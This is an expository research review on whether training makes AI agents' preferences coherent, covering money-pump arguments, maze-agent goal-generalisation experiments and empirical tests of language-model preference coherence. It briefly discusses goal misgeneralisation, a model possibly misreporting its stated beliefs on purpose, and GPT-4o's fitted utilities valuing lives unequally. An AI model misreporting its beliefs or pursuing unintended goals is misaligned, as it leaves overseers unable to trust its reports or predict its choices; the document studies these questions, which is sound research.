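Even if a developer obtained a regret bound, it would not certify coherence, although it would limit how much reward a cycle could lose. For example, suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, whichever two are offered. A policy that always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A has cyclic preferences. Its only mistake is picking C over A, which loses 0.02, so its average regret over the three questions is below 0.01.

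When a policy's choices among three options form a cycle, its total regret over the three questions equals the difference in true reward between the best and worst options. In one direction the policy loses this amount in a single choice, and in the other it loses the same amount over two choices. If the average regret over the three questions is at most $\varepsilon$, the options in a cycle can therefore differ in true reward by at most $3\varepsilon$. A bound on the average regret over all prompts gives much weaker protection, because a policy can have a high-regret cycle among three questions that rarely come up.

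## Whether training pressure makes agents coherent

Preferences that run in a circle cost an agent something when somebody exploits them. Some writers conclude that nobody needs to certify coherence, because any training that makes an agent capable will also make it coherent. Their argument turns on dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative would leave the agent better off in a way it cares about and worse off in no way. The argument runs:

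- An agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy.
- Capable trained agents don't follow dominated strategies.
- Capable trained agents therefore act as if they maximise expected utility.

If both premises were true, we would have a procedure certificate for every kind of training that produces capable agents, regardless of the raters' choices or the starting model.

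### Yudkowsky's version

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) credits Steve Omohundro with first sketching the argument and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, with developing it. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky applies it to choices that violate independence as well as to cyclic preferences.

Suppose someone prefers a certain 1 million dollars to a 90% chance of 5 million, but also prefers a 45% chance of 5 million to a 50% chance of 1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a coin flip in front, where heads means getting nothing. Now imagine a switch that selects the prize. It starts at A, the certain million, and its other setting is B, the 90% chance of 5 million. Before the coin flip, this person pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. The choice is now between a certain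 million and a 90% chance of 5 million, so the person pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving it alone would have brought the same million and saved two cents. (Someone who foresaw the second payment would have kept the first penny, so this simple version catches only the short-sighted.)

The second premise concerns what happens to such habits under training. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky expects any sufficiently strong and general optimisation to remove a dominated behaviour when a better one is easy to compute. He does not assume that the agent knows any decision theory. The agent or its programmers may notice that it is wasting money, or reinforcement learning may favour whatever behaviour avoids the waste.

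He does not expect perfect coherence, which would take too much computation. For example, an agent might give a theorem a lower probability than it later gives to the theorem together with a helpful lemma, because it had not thought of the lemma the first time. He concludes that people should not be able to predict any large violation in advance, since the agent or its training could have found and removed whatever people can find easily. He says the argument could fail if optimisation missed one particular kind of incoherence, or if the incoherence did the agent no harm. Unless the conclusion is extremely probable, he advises against relying on it for a safe development method without other safeguards, so using the argument in place of a certificate would go against his advice.

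### What the theorems assume

Yudkowsky writes that a "large family of coherence theorems" supports the first premise, though he describes his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not proofs. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose objection Bales cites, replies that no theorem establishes the premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Yudkowsky points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. That theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so much of the case for the premise depends on whether incomplete preferences lead to losses.

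Incomplete preferences are easy to mistake for indifference. Suppose a planning system can give a town a library (A), the same library with an extra 1,000 dollars for books (A+), or a swimming pool (B). It prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either A or A+. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer A+ to B. An agent's preferences are incomplete if it has no preference between two options and still has none after a small improvement to one of them.

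Such a gap can show up in choice frequencies, even when the system has to choose. Suppose the system picks A over B half the time and A+ over A 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would then pick A+ over B 95% of the time, but a system with a gap might stay close to 50%. An evaluator could therefore detect the gap by checking whether the system's choices fit the formula.

The money pump against incompleteness starts with the system holding A+. The system may accept an offer to swap A+ for B because it doesn't prefer A+ to B, and it may then accept an offer to swap B for A. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A when it could have kept A+, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

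But the system's preferences don't require it to accept both swaps. Thornley proposes that it avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, after giving up A+ for B, the system must refuse A, which is worse than A+, so it keeps B. Refusing doesn't violate its preferences, because it never preferred A to B.

The same holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee what it will be offered and how it will choose. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now faces a choice between Y and Z. The rule could cause trouble only if it ruled out Y, because X is better than Y, and left Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, X would then be better than both Y and Z, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned X down. An agent taken by surprise can still end up with Z, but its loss then comes from not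 knowing what it would be offered.

Bales is not persuaded. He suspects that the money pump against incompleteness works for his purpose, which is to model how advanced AI will behave, whereas Thornley asks whether such a system would actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales does not develop this reply, but one point in its favour is that a system that swaps A+ for B and then refuses A behaves just like one that ranks B above A. The rule gradually makes an agent act as if it had the preferences it lacks, although which preferences it appears to have can depend on its history.

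An agent also needs memory to follow the rule. A language model that starts each conversation from scratch has no record of what it turned down in the last one, so a trader could get around the rule by offering the two swaps in separate conversations. The rule also makes the answer to "B or A?" depend on earlier offers, so an evaluator who asks each question in isolation will not observe this dependence. Both points matter for proposals, discussed later, to deliberately train agents to have incomplete preferences.

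Bales accepts that exploitability arguments exist for the other three axioms but finds none for continuity. The nearest is about an agent that would never accept any chance of some terrible outcome, however small, in exchange for an improvement. Such an agent will pay a penny to avoid that outcome whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk. Bales notes that mathematicians have built models of choice without continuity, and even without completeness, so a defender of the argument could settle for fewer axioms and a conclusion weaker than expected-utility maximisation.

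### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

Bales also doubts the second premise, and begins with what he calls "handwavey" evidence. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they survive fierce competition. Researchers have reported that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because more intelligent creatures have finer-grained preferences, which can conflict in more ways. These comparisons are suggestive at best, since boards and animals aren't trained on millions of examples with a numerical reward.

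His comparison of drawbacks and benefits is stronger. An exploitable preference does harm only if it leads to actual losses. To cause them, an adversary must know about the preference, want to exploit it and be able to make the necessary offers. Even an agent that satisfies every axiom is still vulnerable to threats, lies and better-informed traders, so a determined adversary can usually find another way to exploit it.

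Immunity also has drawbacks. Effort spent on making preferences consistent could have gone into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly takes an impossible amount of computation when an agent represents the world in fine detail. Even an AI system that trains its own successor faces a drawback. If the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a transitive successor must lack at least one of those preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, which the original system regards as paying for something worse.

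Bales concludes that the disadvantages plausibly outweigh the benefits and that we should not expect advanced systems to be fully immune. The computational objection barely weakens Yudkowsky's prediction, which is only that violations will be removed if they are easy to find and fix. The other disadvantages weaken it more, because they mean an agent may keep a violation that people can easily predict if the violation rarely causes it a loss.

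Even if both premises were true, a developer might learn nothing from the conclusion. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences seem cyclic, but one can also say that it most wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, in which case it maximises utility. One can describe any behaviour this way, so saying that an agent maximises expected utility rules out nothing unless one restricts which utility functions count.

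Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely than others. She also points out that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can describe it that way. Both replies seem right, but a certificate must also specify in advance how options are described. If it treats an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 as the same option, the fruit trader doesn't count as coherent, and training would have to produce coherence under that description.

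### A pressure of unknown strength

Despite these objections, coherence arguments still give some reason to expect advanced systems to become more coherent, according to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), though the pressure towards coherence may often be too weak to matter. Grace (2021) identifies three ways this pressure could act: an agent may have reasons to reform its own preferences, the people and processes that produce agents may favour coherent ones, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

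AI Impacts also sets out conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent has to be able to detect the incoherence, which may lie in a logical relation among many preferences. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to deserve attention. The agent has to respond by becoming coherent rather than deciding that losing money is fine because each step was an improvement. It also has to be able to change its preferences. A language model in ordinary use generally fails this last condition, since a conversation doesn't change its weights. Its developers can change the weights, but they mostly want the model to share their preferences, and any coherence it gains would come from theirs.

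Bales reaches a similar position. He expects the pressure to avoid exploitation to push systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they are likely to meet and in those where someone is likely to exploit them. This is a reasonable expectation about the direction of change, but a pressure of unknown strength isn't enough for a certificate, which needs a limit on violations and a probability that training meets it.

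### What training can correct

In reinforcement learning, this pressure works through reward. Training corrects an exploitable disposition only if someone exploits it during training and this lowers reward, or if correcting another disposition happens to change it too. Suppose a particular cycle would lead to a loss in one episode out of 10 million, and the developers train for a million episodes. There is about a 90% chance that the loss never occurs in training, in which case no update penalises it. The same cycle could cause large losses after release, when users run the system billions of times or an adversary searches for it.

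When exploitation does occur in training, the agent can learn to avoid the loss without acquiring transitive preferences. A trading agent that keeps losing money on circular swaps might become transitive, but it might instead refuse every third swap or avoid the counterparty who offers them. Any of these habits would raise its reward, but each would lead to different behaviour with a new counterparty. The reward lost to a cycle can also be too small for training to remove the cycle, as in the earlier example of three questions and a KL penalty.

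Training leaves an agent's goal undetermined in much the same way. An agent trained in mazes where it is always rewarded for reaching a red cross earns the same reward whether it seeks red things, crosses or only red crosses. The difference appears when it meets a blue cross and a red ring. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent out of distribution but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. This is a failure of fidelity, not coherence, because an agent that reliably heads for red objects when its developers wanted crosses can still have transitive preferences.

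### Maze agents and unfamiliar pairs

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether agents have coherent preferences in situations that training left open. They used 8-by-8 mazes, which the agents saw as small images. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object, had at most 200 steps to do so, and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Each goal object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring.

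The main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve each learned to seek a single object, with one agent for each combination of colour and shape. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents further on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Other agents, some of which trained in mazes that also held a worthless second object, brought the total to 298.

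Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. The 108 agents in the main analysis had never seen two objects together. Nothing in their training rewarded consistent choices between objects, and nobody had exploited the agents' inconsistencies.

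Brown and Young tested coherence by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each object for each agent, using three-quarters of the pairs, and then predicting the agent's choices in the rest. Across all 298 agents, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The standard error across agents was 0.18 points, which implies that accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The agents were about equally coherent by this measure, although they had learned to seek different things.

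Some of the failures are probably noise. An agent with no preference between two objects would show a gap of at least 10 points more than a third of the time, even if it reached one or the other in all 100 episodes. But predicting which object an agent will choose more often is easier than predicting how often it will choose it, and the scores could predict this correctly for nine pairs in ten even if the agent's preferences contained some cycles. Every object in the held-out pairs also appeared in the pairs used to fit the scores. The result therefore supports approximate coherence over a fixed set of objects.

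These agents became fairly coherent without any pressure from exploitation, so this result gives little support to the argument from exploitation. A simpler explanation is that the network learned to respond to colours and shapes. If an agent's attraction to an object is roughly the sum of its attraction to the object's colour and to its shape, then every object has a score and the agent's choices are mostly consistent. This coherence is a by-product of how the network generalises, so it might disappear where the options do not share a few simple features.

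### How training history shaped the goals

Shape usually mattered more than colour to the agents. Crosses attracted them most strongly, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least effect. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds mostly went to red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Both were rewarded for reaching a red object of a particular shape, so a developer who watched only the training mazes could not have told which feature each would follow.

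Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. For example, when trained on red crosses, an agent that already sought red objects learned a much weaker preference for crosses than an untrained agent did. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the final preferences substantially, but Brown and Young found no strong order effects when the goals had no feature in common.

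They explain these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The method replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training changes them. An object with features $\phi$ has the value

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where the matrix $S$ controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. The simulated agent reaches a lone goal object with probability $p = \sigma(v)$. Training raises

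$$p + \tau h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of that probability, a measure of how uncertain the result is, and $\tau$ sets how much the simulation favours uncertainty. If the simulated training runs to convergence, it stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. Each stage makes the smallest change to $w$ that achieves this and leaves everything else as it was.

A simplified version reproduces the main findings. In it, every feature starts at zero, all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, and training stops when the values of the goal's colour and shape add up to 1.

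| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is already worth 0.5, so the second stage only needs to add another 0.5, which it divides between red and cross. The value of diamonds doesn't change, because no diamond appears in the second stage. This agent would prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, although its most recent training rewarded it for reaching crosses. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end at 0.5 whichever goal came first.

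The full method has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions, using a loss that is zero when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. The last column gives the share of cases in which each version correctly predicted a clear preference between two objects, ignoring episodes in which the agent reached neither.

| Prediction method | Loss, all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Correct preference |
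|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 79.0% |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 78.6% |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 71.7% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | none |

Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices reach a loss of 0.092, so the method closes most of the gap between guessing and the best that any set of scores can do. The most impressive result, in the middle column, is that the method made useful predictions about agents with two stages of training after seeing only agents with one. Leaving out the earlier stages makes every figure worse. The order of the stages adds much less on average, though Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not yet capture its effects fully.

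A method of this kind could eventually help with a procedure certificate, because it predicts an agent's preferences before training. For now it predicts only which object an agent will prefer. It assumes coherence by giving every object a score, so it cannot predict that a particular training history will produce cyclic preferences. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with a single random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this, but they did not measure how much results vary between runs of the same procedure, and a procedure certificate depends on that variation.

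The experiments used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training. Brown and Young note that much longer training might weaken the early goals. A language model goes through more stages, starts from a huge body of text and chooses among options that can't be listed the way the experiments' four colours and six shapes can. The finding most likely to carry over to language models is that a model's final preferences depend on its whole training history, which agrees with what the KL formula implies about the starting model.

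## How coherent the preferences of language models are

Developers release language models without certifying that their preferences are coherent, but researchers can measure how coherent those preferences are after ordinary training. The result depends heavily on the test. When recent models choose between outcomes from a fixed list, their choices contain few cycles. Their choices are less coherent when researchers improve one of the outcomes or swap the order of the options.

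### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to pick the most informative ones to ask about.

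They then fitted a version of the Thurstone model, in which each outcome $x$ has a mean utility $m_x$ and a variance $s_x^2$:

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, this one cannot reproduce a majority cycle, so it would fit a language model with many such cycles poorly.

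More capable models, as measured by MMLU scores, had fewer cycles and fitted the formula better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from choosing by coin flip. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of a lottery, fitted from the model's choices, with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Expected utility theory requires the two to be equal, and the difference between them shrank as capability rose.

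Others have found similar results with newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four subject areas. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare every pair of 144 teaching scenarios and found that 99.78% of sampled triples were transitive.

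The last figure is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from easy comparisons. A third of the scenarios followed a teaching principle, a third were neutral and a third violated one. A chooser that ranked these three groups in that order, and flipped a coin for each pair within a group, would be transitive on 97.3% of triples. GPT-5.1 scored higher than this baseline.

Fitted utilities can also reveal preferences that nobody intended. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Those choices fitted a utility function well, which suggests that a model's preferences can be coherent and still be objectionable.

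### Making an outcome better

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes might not predict choices about outcomes outside that list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by changing some of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They chose outcomes with one property that could improve by degrees, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder. Human checkers marked 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the versions, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

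Ajayi and colleagues compared all seven versions on each ladder with the same 30 statements, asking each question ten times in each order. Each combination of a ladder and a statement gives a curve of seven choice rates, so each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the rate never falls as the outcome improves. For example, a curve fails if the model picks the fourth version over the statement 50% of the time and the fifth version 48% of the time.

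The table shows the models tested both with and without reasoning, which is text a model generates to work through a question before answering. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant rising trend.

| Model | No falls, without reasoning | No falls, with reasoning | Rising trend, without | Rising trend, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
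| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning reduced the number of falls in five of the six models and increased it in GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Without reasoning, two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B, had no falls on 60.0% and 58.2% of curves, about the same as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Mistral Small, tested only with reasoning, had no falls on 59.8% of curves. The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%.

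When models chose directly between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the one the ladder ranked higher 97.3% of the time on average. If a model's preference for an option falls far enough when the option is improved, its preferences therefore form a cycle. For example, a model might prefer an excellent generator to a decent one, and a decent generator to free bus travel, but prefer free bus travel to the excellent generator. A list that includes only the decent generator and the bus travel can't reveal this cycle, and a utility function fitted to that list doesn't show where the excellent generator should rank.

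Part of the contrast with *Utility Engineering* comes from how the two tests count errors. Suppose a model's choices against one statement should switch once, from the statement to the ladder outcome, near the middle of the ladder. If each of the seven choices has an independent 6% chance of being wrong, about 26% of curves will contain a fall. If the model should prefer the statement to all seven versions, about 31% will. So a utility function can predict 94% of choices even when more than a quarter of whole curves fail. The better models in the table have failure rates close to that, but GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning does far worse.

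### How much the strictness matters

Sampling noise can also make a measured curve fall. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a passing curve with choice rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If those were a model's true rates and a researcher estimated each one from 20 independent answers, the measured curve would fall somewhere more than half the time. The problem was smaller in their experiment, because they turned random sampling off and most choice rates were near 0% or 100%.

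Each curve has six steps. If falls occurred independently, the average score of 59.5% would correspond to a fall at about 8% of steps. The rate would be about 20% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning and under 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

Ajayi and colleagues also used less strict measures. The closest monotone curve, one that never changes direction, fitted the measured choice rates with an average $R^2$ of 0.93. They also fitted a regression that predicts choices from a version's position on its ladder and the statement it competes with. Given one held-out trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it did not, the regression ranked the first higher 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the positions. The models clearly respond to improvements in the outcomes, but unevenly.

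The strict test is too lenient in that it passes flat curves. A model that always named the first option would choose every version 50% of the time and pass on all 3,000 curves. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning, and its curves were notably flat. Its flat curves could be coherent, since a model that cares far more about world peace than about somebody's savings should choose peace against all seven versions of the savings. But a high score on such curves is weak evidence that the model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases.

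Flatness may also explain some of the benefit of reasoning. In all six models, the share of curves with a significant rising trend fell with reasoning. But flatness probably isn't the whole explanation, because reasoning also made the GPT-5.4 models' held-out choices more predictable from position on the ladder, most of all for Nano.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not increase with scale, because GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the larger standard model both with and without reasoning. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, might make preferences more coherent, but they did not test this. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with a much wider range of ability and found that the more capable ones were more coherent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same trend on new sets of options. Capability may therefore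 affect coherence a lot among weak models and much less among strong ones.

The results also varied by topic. With reasoning, models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, but the evidence is thin because only three ladders concern personal freedom and only one concerns religion, the other topic they single out.

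### Order effects and other objections to forced choice

Many models favour an option because of where it appears in the question. Mazeika and colleagues handle this by averaging over both orders. According to Autenrieth, they argue that order effects mostly reflect indifference, so a pair whose answer flips with the order should count as close to 50-50.

Averaging a model's choices over both orders is a reasonable way to estimate its ranking of the options. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 90% of the time when X comes first and 30% of the time when X comes second, which averages to 60%. If the model adds the same bonus to the log-odds of whichever option comes first, the average always favours the option with the higher underlying score. But a user typically asks a question in only one order, and in this example that order determines whether the model usually chooses X or Y.

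Tak and colleagues treat the same behaviour as incoherent. In their test of completeness, a model passes a question only if it chooses the same outcome in both orders. A model that always names the first option would score zero on this test, but if its answers were averaged over the two orders, it would look indifferent between all outcomes and satisfy every axiom. Neither convention is wrong, but a certifier would have to state which one they used. The earlier analysis of KL-penalised training is a reason to expect such habits to survive, because ideal training leaves the starting model's bias in the log-odds.

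Researchers could check whether indifference explains the order effect by slightly improving one option. If the model is indifferent between X and Y, it should choose an improved X over Y whichever is listed first. If its answer still depends on the order, either its preferences are incomplete or the content of the options has little effect on its answer.

Another objection is that the models' answers have no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so even for them the utilities often failed to predict a free answer. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance on tasks by using the models' preferences as incentives, but this had no reliable effect. The same paper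 studies choices between real tasks instead of stated preferences. It confirms that coherence increases with capability, but cites another 2026 study of revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence.

A model's choices on one set of topics may also do little to predict its choices on others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that evidence from both people and language models calls into question the common assumption that a model whose answers match a culture's views on a few issues will match them on the rest. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since even a better version of the same outcome can disrupt the pattern.

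### Tests of the expected utility axioms

Tak and colleagues tested all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms with separate sets of questions. For transitivity, they asked about every pair from a set of three options, including moral choices such as whether to lie to save a life or tell the truth and let someone die. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain 20 dollars and a lottery that paid either 30 or 10 dollars, and raised the chance of 30 dollars from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched to the lottery and never switched back. For independence, they added the same extra lottery to both options and checked whether the preference changed.

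Across model families and sizes, models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that using them in economic settings is therefore ungrounded. In the ladder results, models also did better with reasoning, except for GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

The tests of continuity and independence are weaker evidence about the models' own preferences, because the prompts told the models to maximise money. A model can pass by following that instruction and calculating the expected payout. The continuity test also checks a consequence of independence rather than continuity itself, because no finite test can detect a violation of continuity.

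Without such instructions, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, still came close to maximising expected money, but it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance of winning the same prize. Its reasoning also shows that answers can be hard to interpret. When Tak and colleagues offered it a choice between 20 and 30 dollars, its reasoning included a long discussion of whether an AI that cannot receive money should answer "Indifferent".

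In one study, emotional framing changed choices and slightly reduced compliance with the axioms. When a sentence in the prompt told Qwen3-4B to act mildly afraid, it never took a gamble, however good the odds. Consistently refusing to gamble can satisfy the axioms, so a coherence test run only with that sentence, or only without it, could miss that the sentence changed the model's attitude to risk.

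### Whether stated beliefs explain choices

A choice under uncertainty depends on beliefs as well as preferences. A medical model that declines to diagnose a disease may assign it a low probability, or it may penalize false alarms heavily. An evaluator who wants to infer the model's preferences therefore needs to know its beliefs, and the easiest way to learn them is to ask the model for them.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Khurram Yamin and colleagues examine whether language models' answers can be trusted. They gave four models patient descriptions from four diagnostic tasks. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient had a condition, and in another, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

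One test of coherence checks whether the probability a model states is the belief behind its decision. The test assumes only that the model roughly maximises expected utility for some utility function, allowing for randomness and a pull towards a default policy. If a model diagnoses patients using the probabilities it states, each probability should reflect everything the model knows about that patient's condition. Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of heart disease, and diagnoses 20 of them with it. If those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the other 80, the model used information that its stated probability left out.

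All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% to 6% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In half of the combinations, the confidence interval for this improvement included zero or lay below it, so the failures on the more sensitive test shouldn't cause much alarm.

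Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models shifted towards decisions that suit sick patients as they stated higher probabilities of illness. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were consistent with a weaker version of this pattern, and only Llama 4 Scout on childhood fevers clearly violated it. Models that did well on these tests didn't necessarily give probabilities that were consistent with one another.

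If a model passed both tests, its choices would look like those of an approximately rational agent with the stated beliefs, but it could still be misreporting those beliefs on purpose. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed agents as they reasoned in simple grid worlds. The agents reported less uncertainty as they approached a decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in which action they favoured. Researchers therefore can't yet infer a model's preferences from its actions by assuming that it acts on the beliefs it reports.

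### Which stage of training is responsible

The best evidence on when models acquire their values comes from *Value Drifts*, by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025). They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

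Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the rise in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts matched the training data, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

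Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with three methods that use human or AI preferences between answers. PPO is reinforcement learning against a reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use the starting model, and its updates shrink once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of supportive answers after training on UltraFeedback, a popular set of comparisons.

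| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

They describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for some of them but not the 27-point one. They attribute the small changes to common datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite stances. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised support by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. The KL formula predicts that the result depends on the starting model in this way.

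These experiments measure the positions that models take, not whether those positions are consistent with each other. A model can keep the same average stance on immigration while its answers become more or less consistent. So the finding doesn't show that coherence comes from supervised fine-tuning.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining shapes the preferences of language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and training randomness on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment and choice. It found that pretraining was the main cause of these biases and that randomness added a little variation. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining also explains why the utilities of larger models resemble one another, since developers train them on overlapping text.

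The ladder experiment makes only one comparison across training stages, and the result is hard to interpret. The base version of GLM-4.5, which was only pretrained, had no falls on 10.1% of curves, against 70.7% or 79.5% for the fully trained version. However, Ajayi and colleagues calculated the base model's choice rates from its token probabilities instead of counting its answers. Exact probabilities are rarely equal, so they can show tiny falls that would disappear in a count of 20 answers. The base model's average $R^2$ was 0.964, among the highest of any configuration, which suggests that many of its falls were small.

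None of these studies gave one model the same coherence test after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Doing this with the ladders would require scoring all three versions by token probabilities, with reasoning off, and asking each question in both orders. Reasoning has to be off because it improves most models' scores without any further training, and a base model usually can't use it in the same way.

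## Training directly for coherent or specified preferences

Developers can measure how incoherent a model's choices are and train it to reduce that incoherence, or they can choose a particular set of preferences and train the model to have them. Researchers have done the second several times, but a general penalty on incoherent preferences is still a proposal.

### Penalising incoherent answers

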